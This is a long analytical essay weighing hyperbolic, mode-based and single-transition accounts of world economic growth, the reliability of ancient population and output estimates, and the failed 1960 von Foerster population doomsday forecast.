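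Steady growth in technology requires the number of researchers to keep growing exponentially, which in the long run requires exponential population growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. If growth in the number of researchers fell to 0.25% a year, technology in this example would eventually grow by only 0.5% a year.

The other way around this problem is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto. In it, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms keep entering the market and spread research spending more thinly. The incentive to start firms holds growth at a constant rate. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but many industries have become more concentrated. It also implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity in finite time. Davidson doubts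 the details but accepts that some other mechanism might keep growth constant.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth, and about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100. Linear growth is no easier to explain than exponential growth. Research effort has risen greatly since the 1930s, so for growth to have stayed linear, the increasing difficulty of research must have roughly offset the extra effort.

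But the exact-value objection is much stronger for the distant future than for this century. Suppose B is −0.1 or 0.1 instead of 0, and technology now grows by 2% a year with a fixed number of researchers. After two more doublings, which take about 70 years, growth would be 1.7% or 2.3%. Only after ten doublings would it be 1% or 4%. A forecaster who assumed a constant 2% would be wrong, but close enough until 2100. The four doublings in the American record can show only that B has been close to 0, not exactly 0, once the growth in researchers is included.

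Growth theory therefore gives more support to a gradual slowdown than to steady growth, although Christiano considered a slowdown more speculative than his own forecast. The theoretical support for a slowdown depends on people continuing to do the research. Davidson finds that growth in the same semi-endogenous models could accelerate sharply if machines replaced human researchers, because an economy can build more machines as its output grows.

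## The case for sudden changes in growth, and for not choosing a curve

Extending either the long acceleration or the recent trend assumes that a single rule produced the growth in some past period and still holds. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with rapid transitions between them. Ben Garfinkel thinks the evidence clearly shows only one change, around the Industrial Revolution, and no trend leading up to it. Tom Davidson's ignorance story does not specify the shape of the curve.

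### Hanson's growth modes

An economy can accelerate even if each part of it grows at a constant rate. Suppose farming output doubles every 900 years while a tiny industrial sector doubles every 15. For a long time, total output grows at farming's pace because industry is too small to matter. Then, in about a century, industry's share rises from a tenth to nine-tenths, and from then on the total grows at industry's pace.

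Hanson calls each period of steady growth a mode. In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted such modes to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them De Long's. One version of his model adds four exponentials together. The version he prefers combines only three, using this formula for each transition:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the older mode and y is the output of the newer one. If a is 1, the formula simply adds x and y. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 spreads it over a long period. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For the switch to industry he estimates 0.09, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

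| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

Output grew by a factor of about 480 during the hunting era and about 190 during the farming era. It grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming.

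This model fits the data much better than the best hyperbolic curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But it has eight adjustable numbers and a smooth hyperbolic curve has three, so it should fit better. The years since 2000 are a fairer test, and Hanson's preferred version has done badly on them. Its industrial mode grows by 11% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. Hanson attributed the gap to a slow transition that was still under way. Under his formula, total growth is halfway between the rates of the two modes when they are equal in size, which he dated to 2020. World output should therefore now be growing by at least 5.5% a year and speeding up, but it is growing by about 3%. He used De Long's preferred figures, which include an allowance for new goods, but this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800, too little to explain the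 gap. The version with four exponentials is closer, at 4.6% a year, but still too high.

Roodman objects to the model's economics. Taken literally, it implies that every later revolution had already begun among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and that each grew at its own fixed rate until it was large enough to measure. In the version with four exponentials, the last one doubles every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. In the year 1 it would have been 127 doublings smaller, far below the output of one person.

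Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant, a larger economy has more chances to discover one. This removes the absurdity but brings his view closer to the hyperbolic one, because growth again depends on the size of the economy. The two views then differ only in whether the growth rate rises smoothly or in steps.

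### From a few transitions to a doubling in two weeks

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that it will speed growth up by about as much as earlier modes did. He takes two speed-ups from economic history and a third from comparing the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each speed-up gives doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

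The precision is mostly illusory, because it depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has observed. If the industrial mode doubles output every 20 years, as the world economy has recently, it grows only about 45 times as fast as the farming mode. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about five months. Hanson's own version with four exponentials gives a doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

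Even if the modes follow a common pattern, two or three examples are weak evidence about the next one. Among independent draws from the same distribution, the third falls outside the range of the first two two-thirds of the time, and the fourth falls outside the range of the first three half the time. The number of doublings per mode has already gone outside its earlier range, since hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, while industry had passed 9.2 by 2000.

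The dates are therefore even less certain than the speeds. If the industrial mode had lasted as many doublings as one of the two earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote. Counting only the growth of the industrial part since it became dominant gives 2067 or 2075. Other versions give dates from 1963 to 2162.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. The sum of four exponentials would have forecast a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise. But his preferred version would have forecast only a 22-fold rise, because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

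Hanson's wording also became more cautious. In the May 2000 draft, he concludes that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In a later version, which Cold Takes quotes, he writes "could see" instead. In that version's abstract, he puts the new doubling time in days and says the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change. He kept the general picture in a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests*, where he described growth as steady within each age and said that each transition made the economy double at least 50 times faster.

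Cold Takes accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for the modes to follow any pattern. That seems right, but the history still supports the more modest claim that an economy which has twice moved to much faster growth might do so again. Hanson's account also suggests looking for early signs in fast-growing activities. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But Hanson notes that such activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so a fast-growing sector is only weak evidence of a coming transition.

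### A single transition with no trend before it

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel doubts that growth formed even the series of modes that Hanson describes. He compares two accounts of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, growth had been speeding up since the beginning of farming, mainly because larger populations had more ideas, and the revolution continued this trend. In the second, the revolution was a "phase transition", in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began and growth moved from slow to fast within a few centuries. He leans towards the second. He suspects that earlier growth was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling, without even the steady rates that Hanson assumes.

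Garfinkel's best statistical point is that a single jump in growth can also produce a positive B, the scale exponent. In his example, an invented history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would give a B significantly above zero. Roodman's estimate therefore rules out one constant growth rate for all of history, but not a single jump. Telling a jump from a long acceleration requires knowing whether growth was already rising before the jump, and Garfinkel considers most of the early figures too unreliable to show this.

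He therefore relies on other evidence, starting with where the revolution happened. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people and a similar level of development, made almost no technological progress in the same period. If more people means more ideas, Britain is a strange place for growth to take off. This is a good objection to population as the main explanation, but a weaker one to the equation, which describes only the world total. Christiano replied that both regions had been developing unusually fast and that differences of a few centuries were normal random variation on this scale. He would have expected China to have a good chance of innovating and growing rapidly again within another 500 years.

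Garfinkel also argues that the sources of growth changed. He attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, newly farmed land and wider markets, and only a small part to better machines. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could drive a mill beside the river, but nobody could send its power elsewhere. Coal and, later, electricity removed this limit. Modern experience suggests that removing a barrier can have large effects. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and the main difference between them was their institutions.

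Roodman partly answered the complaint that equations like his leave out institutions and culture. Economists use "technology" for anything that lets a society produce more from the same inputs, so the model already includes both. Larger populations may also try more social arrangements and copy the ones that work. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way ideas do. His doubt is reasonable, because a definition broad enough to include every cause of growth does not explain why those causes should follow one equation for ten thousand years.

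### Extra parameters and concrete stories

The discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is mostly about which account to favour by default when the data are this poor. Christiano favoured continuous acceleration with random shocks. He objected that three separate exponentials have too many adjustable numbers. Someone who does not know those numbers in advance has to spread belief over all their possible values, so each particular version starts with a lower probability, however well it fits the data.

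Hanson's model has five more parameters than a smooth hyperbolic curve. If each parameter could take ten distinguishable values, his model's probability is spread over 100,000 times as many versions. If the two kinds of model start out equally likely, the best version of Hanson's must make the data 100,000 times as probable as the best hyperbolic curve does for the two to end up equally likely. Nobody in the discussion carried out this comparison. Roodman complained that almost nobody in the field, Hanson included, had stated a proper model of the errors, without which "fits better" has no exact meaning.

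Christiano's argument is correct, but it counts much more against Hanson's forecast than against Garfinkel's view. Hanson's two-week doubling time depends on particular values for the modes, while Garfinkel's view requires only that something important changed around the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter made much the same distinction, and thought some large shifts were far more probable than any specific set of three. The vaguer claim is easier to believe, but it predicts very little.

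The same commenter found the argument from parameters only mildly compelling. He gave more weight to the specific, fairly convincing stories he could tell about what caused the great shifts in growth, while the stories for continuous growth relied on abstractions such as "knowledge" and "capital". Christiano warned that if there are too many stories, "it starts to get continuous again". He accepted this kind of argument for farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they make, growth can change quickly once they make more than they find. He saw no comparable single cause for the industrial revolution.

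Garfinkel had listed seven differences between premodern and modern economies, including energy, transport, education, finance, attitudes to commerce and organized research. Christiano objected that unless something made all seven change together, a long list is a reason to expect gradual change. Garfinkel answered that we can believe they changed together without knowing why. That is true, but the two sides dispute whether they did, so the list adds nothing to the case for a jump. A causal chain would help more, because several things can change together if each causes the next. Garfinkel described one from the economic historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the resulting growth eventually paid for research. But Christiano noted that growth had already sped up greatly before the supposed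 tipping point, and Allen's chain gives no reason to think that earlier rise was sudden.

Anton Howes, an economic historian, explained in the discussion how sudden improvements can produce smooth growth. Each invention or reform gives a limited boost. The first farmers to replace a plough with a tractor gain the most, later ones gain less, and the boost ends when every farm has a tractor. If such boosts come close together, the total looks like a smooth exponential. The commenter who favoured jumps replied, in effect, that the total still rises in a few big steps if a few boosts are vastly larger than the rest.

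Concrete stories therefore support jumps only where a few causes produced most of the change, which is plausible for farming but much less clear for industry. The growth figures since 1500 also support Christiano, since they rise more gradually than three exponentials would. Garfinkel replied that we shouldn't expect a tidy curve in the middle of a transition, especially one that coincided with the arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia. This is reasonable, but it makes his account hard to test, because almost any path from slow to fast growth would fit it.

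### Whether episodes make another rise less likely

Roodman was more willing than Christiano to accept sudden changes. When he fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He took this as a sign that growth may accelerate in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that no more episodes will come. But he did not think the episodic view by itself made extreme growth less likely.

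He pointed out that Hanson's method, applied repeatedly, also leads to a singularity. Suppose every mode lasts eight doublings and the next one is 150 times as fast. A mode that doubles output every two weeks lasts 16 weeks. The next doubles output every 2.2 hours and lasts 18 hours, and the one after that lasts about seven minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into less than four months. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable and expected physical limits to stop it.

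Roodman is right that replacing the smooth curve with Hanson's steps does not avoid the strange conclusion. But his argument depends on the modes continuing to follow a pattern, and the evidence for that is a couple of transitions. The argument does not apply to Garfinkel, who claims no such pattern. Garfinkel agreed, however, that one transition does not rule out another. He suggested asking how likely the growth rate is to jump again, given that it has jumped twice in human history. He thought the answer should be above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic trend would suggest.

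That figure has no deadline, which makes it much less informative about this century. Christiano suggested adding one by treating acceleration as more or less random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so that each doubling of output carries a significant chance of it. He added that after decades of stagnation, the chance of more stagnation should be higher than this rule implies.

The chance of acceleration in a given doubling depends heavily on what counts as acceleration. In Christiano's list of doublings since the year 0, counting the last one as 20 years, six of the nine doublings after the first were faster than the one before. On that count, some acceleration is quite likely in any given doubling. But none of the six shortened the doubling time by more than two-thirds, and explosive growth would require cutting it from today's 22 years to under three.

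Transitions as large as Hanson's are much rarer. On his figures, the world economy had doubled about 26 times by 2000 and had changed mode twice, or about once every 13 doublings. At the present pace it will double three or four more times by 2100. If each doubling has a one in 13 chance of bringing a new mode, the chance of one by 2100 is a little under one in four. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two events, and counting in years instead of doublings would make it far smaller. Still, it gives even someone who rejects the hyperbolic curve entirely a reason to take the possibility of a great acceleration this century seriously.

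### The ignorance story

Davidson reaches a similar position with fewer assumptions. He thinks we understand past rises in growth so poorly that the historical figures alone neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor justify confidently expecting it. He also thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to exclude another rise.

This argument counts against treating continued growth of 2 or 3% as nearly certain. It does not depend on Roodman's equation or Hanson's modes, and the increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution is enough to support it even if all the older figures are wrong. The argument also applies to slower growth, since someone who does not understand why growth rose cannot be confident that it will not fall. Davidson finds stagnation highly plausible.

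But ignorance does not provide a probability. Someone who neither rules out explosive growth by 2100 nor expects it could give it a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and these might call for very different preparations. Davidson starts from the ignorance story and then relies on growth theory to move away from it. He also built simple numerical models to turn past changes in growth into probabilities, and their results depend on how much weight old observations get.

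Garfinkel and Christiano also ended up close to this view. Garfinkel wrote that "we may in fact just be very ignorant", since he would be surprised if one variable and a little noise could describe ten thousand years of economic history. Christiano said that his conclusion from historical extrapolation was "maybe, maybe not", and that this was still an important change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past.

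He nevertheless stood by his 2017 remark that acceleration will probably continue, and thought this equally true if history consists of separate revolutions. Garfinkel's own odds support him on acceleration at some point in the future, but they give much less support to his estimate that the economy would be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. A smooth curve can be used to project a date from the present growth rate, but two past revolutions provide only a rough base rate. At one transition in 13 doublings, the most likely outcome for this century is that no new growth mode appears.

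## Whether the ancient figures can bear the argument

Nobody measured the output of the world economy in 3000 BCE, so researchers such as De Long multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of average income. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and gets $1.6 billion. Of the 36 figures in Roodman's preferred series, 21 are for dates before 1500. If these are mostly guesswork, growth may have been accelerating for a much shorter time than the series suggests.

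### Incomes filled in from population

Maddison put average income at $467 in the year 1 and $453 in the year 1000, in 1990 prices. Roodman uses both figures and assumes $400 for 10,000 BCE. For the other 18 dates before 1500, he assumes that income moves in proportion to population, with both on logarithmic scales. For example, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1, and the 1000 BCE population of 50 million is 68% of the way between them on a logarithmic scale. His income figure for 1000 BCE is therefore 68% of the way from $400 to $467 on a logarithmic scale, or $444.

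This rule produces a smooth series whether or not incomes moved smoothly. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land. But in Roodman's series, average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell. He acknowledges the problem.

De Long, whose figures Christiano used, inferred early incomes differently. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, faster population growth went together with higher incomes, and De Long applied this relationship to the previous million years. Any acceleration in population growth therefore also raises his income estimates, so it enters his output figures twice. His method gave a large rise in income between the years 1 and 1000 and a small one from 1000 to 1500, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall followed by a large rise.

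However, errors in income matter less than errors in population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, income in Roodman's series rises by 56%, while population rises 110-fold.

### Population figures from an atlas

Roodman and Kremer both took most of their premodern population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The Yale economist Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones made their estimates. His paper, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, appeared in the Journal of Economic History in 2023.

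McEvedy and Jones worked backwards from the first census where they could. Elsewhere they gave the same growth rate to places they thought similar, or judged how many people a given kind of economy could support. They acknowledged that there was "really nothing on which to base any calculations" for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures anyway. The population exactly doubles between the year 1 and the year 1000 in 35% of the 82 countries with figures for both dates.

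They also defended their world total for the year 1 by saying that it fitted an "exponentially rising curve" better than a rival estimate did. The smooth rise in these figures therefore partly reflects an assumption that went into them, which makes it poor evidence of how the true total grew. This does not show that the figures were fitted to a hyperbolic curve, because a strictly exponential curve has a constant growth rate.

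Such methods can miss changes in the growth rate, as the figures for England show. In the atlas, England's population grows by 750,000 between 1600 and 1650 and by another 750,000 by 1700. Historians who worked back from the 1841 census, using estimates of births, deaths and migration, found much faster growth in the first half-century and a slight fall in the second.

The oldest figures are weaker still. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Roodman used the same atlas as Kremer for this period, so seven of his 36 figures probably have the same origin. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is little evidence of accuracy because researchers copied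 and adjusted one another's numbers.

### How much of the acceleration depends on them

The table gives the population figures in Roodman's series, with growth rates calculated from them.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 168 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 168 to 265 | 0.05% |
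| 1000–1500 | 265 to 438 | 0.10% |
| 1500–1820 | 438 to 1,042 | 0.27% |

Growth speeds up until the year 1, then slows for a thousand years. The evidence for the early speed-up comes mostly from the figures that Garfinkel traced to one paragraph. The comparison between the periods before and after the year 1 depends on a single population estimate for that year. If the world had 237 million people then instead of 168 million, average growth was the same in the ten thousand years before as in the fifteen hundred years after. Roodman's uncertainty range for that estimate is plus or minus 75%, which easily includes 237 million.

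Christiano had a good argument for expecting the comparison to hold despite such errors. If population rose fivefold between the years 0 and 1700 and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have risen 13,000-fold over those ten thousand years, which nobody believes. But he conceded that if it only doubled between 0 and 1500, the implied earlier rise is a plausible 100-fold. He provisionally accepted that the data from 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them removes the slow growth of the first millennium, one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration.

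Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the atlas's population figures up to 1700 and found that B, the scale exponent, could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. So even taken at face value, the premodern figures do not show that growth was accelerating. He put little weight on this result because the data are poor.

Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed about which value of B mattered. Garfinkel had defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, as Kremer had found. Roodman replied that any B above 0 leads to infinite output, so rejecting 1 rejects only one speed of acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. Roodman is right about forecasts, but the ancient data still don't establish that B is above 0, because Garfinkel's range includes 0. Roodman's own estimate for population, 0.56, is just above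 the top of that range and comes from data that include the industrial revolution.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeologists' counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which some researchers use to track ancient populations. The counts show separate bursts of growth in different regions, often around the time intensive farming began there. Roodman thought this evidence made sudden accelerations more plausible. Christiano distrusted it because changes in how people live also affect what remains they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the counts provide no evidence about whether growth was hyperbolic.

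None of this casts doubt on the speed-up as a whole. World population has recently grown by about 1% a year. At that rate, the billion people of 1820 would have descended from just two people around 200 BCE. Growth must once have been far slower than it is now, however bad the early figures are. It is still unclear whether the growth rate had been rising for ten thousand years or for only a few hundred.

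### A stable forecast can come from an unsupported model

Roodman tested how much errors in the data would change his forecast. He took published uncertainty ranges, which widen from 1% for the year 2000 to 100% for 10,000 BCE, and shifted all his figures down accordingly, then all of them up. This made the earliest figure 2.7 times smaller or larger. Lowering the figures moved the median date of infinite output from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. Switching to De Long's series moved the date more, but still by only nine years.

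The forecast barely moves because output doubled more than 15 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and an error by a factor of 2.7 at the start is only about one and a half doublings. But Roodman's test shifts all the figures in the same direction, which hardly changes the shape of the curve. It therefore leaves out the kind of error that matters most to Garfinkel, such as a figure for the year 1 that is too low while its neighbours are about right.

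There is also a more basic problem with this defence. Since growth is proportional to y^B, a forecaster needs only two growth rates, g₁ and g₂, at two sizes of economy, y₁ and y₂, to calculate B:

B = ln(g₂ / g₁) / ln(y₂ / y₁)

In Roodman's figures, output grew by about 0.045% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and by about 3.8% a year between 1950 and 2019. The midpoints of output in the two periods, on a logarithmic scale, are $21 billion and $20 trillion. Growth was 85 times as fast in an economy about 945 times as large, which gives a B of 0.65. The table shows the same calculation with the earliest figure 2.7 times smaller and 2.7 times larger, along with the time left before infinite output for an economy now growing at 3.1%.

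| Output in 10,000 BCE | Growth per year to 1500 | B | Years to infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | 0.053% | 0.58 | 56 |
| $1.6 billion | 0.045% | 0.65 | 50 |
| $4.3 billion | 0.036% | 0.73 | 44 |

This forecast is also fairly stable, but the calculation does not depend on how growth got from the first rate to the second. Growth could have risen gradually for millennia or jumped in a single year, as in Garfinkel's invented history, and the result would be the same. Any series that starts slow and ends fast therefore produces a forecast that reaches infinity. So Roodman's test shows that bad data would not change his answer much if the equation is right, but it is not evidence that the equation is right. As Roodman notes, his simulated ranges also leave out uncertainty about the structure of the model.

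Garfinkel concluded more generally that when the growth of some quantity has recently risen a lot, a hyperbolic curve will often be the simplest one that fits acceptably. He suspected that extending such a curve usually gives poor predictions, because a rise in growth more often comes from a one-off change.

### Testing the errors

Roodman's full method uses every figure in order, so it can reveal more than two growth rates can, but only through the errors. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he pointed out that even a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline fits any history exactly if an error term makes up the difference. A good fit therefore means little until someone tests the errors. To do that, a researcher has to specify what the errors should look like if the curve is correct. Usually they should be independent, so that one error doesn't help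 predict the next. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, all the later errors have the same sign, and the curve is probably wrong.

Roodman made this point partly to defend Kremer. Garfinkel had written that Kremer's main regressions showed only that population growth had increased, and Roodman objected that Kremer had also tested his errors. Garfinkel answered that he had not meant his claim to cover those tests.

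Roodman's own model fails a statistical test of its fit to the data. For each date, the model gives a range of possible outputs, and Roodman notes the percentile at which actual output falls. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be unrelated to the one before. His preferred version passes the test for even spread, though he suspects only because the sample is small. It fails the test for independence with a p-value of 0.007, meaning that independent percentiles would look at least this related less than 1% of the time. The other three versions also fail the independence test.

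The pattern is clearest during the industrial revolution. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded the 90th percentile of his predictions from earlier data. If the 14 figures he tested were independent, three in a row that high would occur only about 1% of the time.

This is better evidence against a smooth curve than anything in the ancient record, because it comes from the period with better data. It suggests that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, as Garfinkel believes. But Garfinkel has not tested his own account in a comparable way, and he admitted that he had never really said what result would have counted in favour of the hyperbolic hypothesis.

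### Starting a million years ago

The model does worst on the period before farming. Because Roodman's equation includes decay, it has a break-even level of output. An economy below that level tends to shrink towards zero, and one above it tends to take off, although random shocks can change the outcome. The table compares this level with the first figure in each of Roodman's four versions.

| First date | Figures after 1950 | Output at first date | Break-even output | Chance of never taking off |
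|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | yearly | $50 million | $77 million | 98% |
| 1,000,000 BCE | one per decade | $50 million | $45 million | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | $1,600 million | $1,158 million | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | one per decade | $1,600 million | $69 million | under 1 in 100 million |

In the first version, the economy starts below the break-even level, and only one of 99 simulated histories takes off while the other 98 decay. The starting figure of $50 million comes from a 1960 guess that 125,000 people were alive at the start of the simulation. Another researcher put the population of roughly that period at 500,000, but Roodman found that the inputs given for that estimate multiply to 9.65 million. These estimates vary too widely to tell whether humanity started above or below the break-even level.

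In the model, the chance of a takeoff in the Stone Age also depends on how often the series records output after 1950, because the model fits one set of constants to every period. This dependence is absurd as a claim about history, and it supports Roodman's view that the model leaves out a great deal. One set of constants evidently cannot describe both a million years of near-standstill and the growth of the last few centuries.

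Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly because he thinks language, which he dates to 40,000 or 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. This is sensible, but it implies that the process behind growth has changed at least once. Anyone who extends his curve through this century has to assume that the process has not changed again since 10,000 BCE, and the run of high errors in the nineteenth century suggests it may have.

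## Whether the slowdown since the 1960s ended the acceleration

The best-known forecast from a hyperbolic curve has failed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. World output has stayed closer to its hyperbolic curve, but the slowdown in population growth that made the forecast fail may also have ended the acceleration of output.

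### The 1960 population forecast

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, like fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against the hazards of nature, so they let the growth rate rise with the number of people. They collected 24 published estimates of world population since the time of Christ, discarded any that seemed to copy another, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. They arrived at this formula:

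population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. The scale exponent B is close to 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, and each doubling takes half the time remaining before the curve reaches infinity.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date of 13 November 2026 a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. Roodman suspects that the group chose the date informally and then fitted the other two numbers, because fitting all three at once would have been hard with a slide rule.

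The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Middle of | Population by the formula (billions) | Growth rate by the formula | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 2.1% | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 3.8% | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 16% | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 268% | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for about thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But population growth had peaked long before, at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *World population*. The formula called for only 1.6% that year, so population ran ahead of the curve, which took three decades to catch up.

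The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than total population did. The formula required 2% growth by 1977 and 3% by 1994, but actual growth had dropped below 2% during the 1970s and was still falling. For almost twenty years, total population seemed to confirm the curve even though the process behind it had stopped. The level of world output could mislead in the same way, so its growth rate is a safer guide.

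*Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that population growth had fallen below 1% by 2020. In 2026 it is about 0.83%. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Its projection for 2100 is 6% lower than the one it made a decade earlier.

Growth fell because families became smaller. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that keeping population constant would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and would need a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". They listed proposals such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Most of the fall happened without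 such controls because, as Cohen says, people chose to have fewer children.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha reads it as a warning that such growth could not continue and that people should act before finite resources stopped it. Even if the forecast was not meant seriously, the curve failed after passing tests that look impressive. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extending their data by only 4%.

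The extension was 4% in calendar years but enormous in doublings, because the formula fits infinitely many doublings into the last 67 years. Population doubled about four times between the year 1 and 1960. It has doubled about one and a half times since, which was enough for it to depart from the curve.

Extending the curve backwards also gives absurd results. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

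None of this directly refutes a hyperbolic curve for output. A commenter on Roodman's essay thought the population model had broken down, as models of early growth naturally do, because at some level of income people stopped turning economic progress into more children. But the commenter saw less direct evidence of such a break in gross world product. Roodman also notes that output growth has slowed less than population growth.

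But Roodman's own results for population show how a hyperbolic model can hide a break. When he fits his model to population up to 2019, the median date at which projected population becomes infinite moves from 2026 to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. B is still positive, so the model still predicts that growth will speed up as population rises, and it can account for sixty years of falling growth only as random variation. A forecaster who refits the curve each time growth falls short will keep getting later dates and never learn that the curve no longer applies.

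### How surprising recent output is

When Roodman fits his model of output only to earlier data, output in 1980 falls between the 40th and 50th percentiles of its predictions. The figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 all fall between the 20th and 30th.

None of these figures is surprising on its own, since about a quarter of them should be that low, but four in a row is more unusual. If the 14 figures he tested were independent, a run of four at or below the 30th percentile would occur about 6% of the time, compared with about 1% for the run of high values during the industrial revolution. By this test, the last few decades are mild evidence against the long pattern.

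The test is lenient, though, because each prediction starts from the latest actual output, so shortfalls don't accumulate from one prediction to the next. The data used to predict the later decades also include the earlier slow ones, which lowers the predictions. Even so, Roodman concludes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. When he fits the model to all the data at once, the percentiles fall at every step from 1960 onwards. One would expect this steady decline from a change in the process rather than from chance, which would scatter the percentiles.

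### Fifty years, or two and a half doublings

Roodman points out that growth has slowed before and that each slowdown ended with a burst of innovation, such as the one during the European Enlightenment. The longest earlier slowdown in his figures runs from about 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and the table compares it with the period since 1970. The last row shows how much growth should have sped up during each period if B is 0.55, his preferred estimate.

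| | 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1970–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in years | 1,200 | 49 |
| Rise in output | 1.7-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Doublings of output | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Average growth per year | 0.05% | 3.5% |
| Expected speed-up of growth | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |

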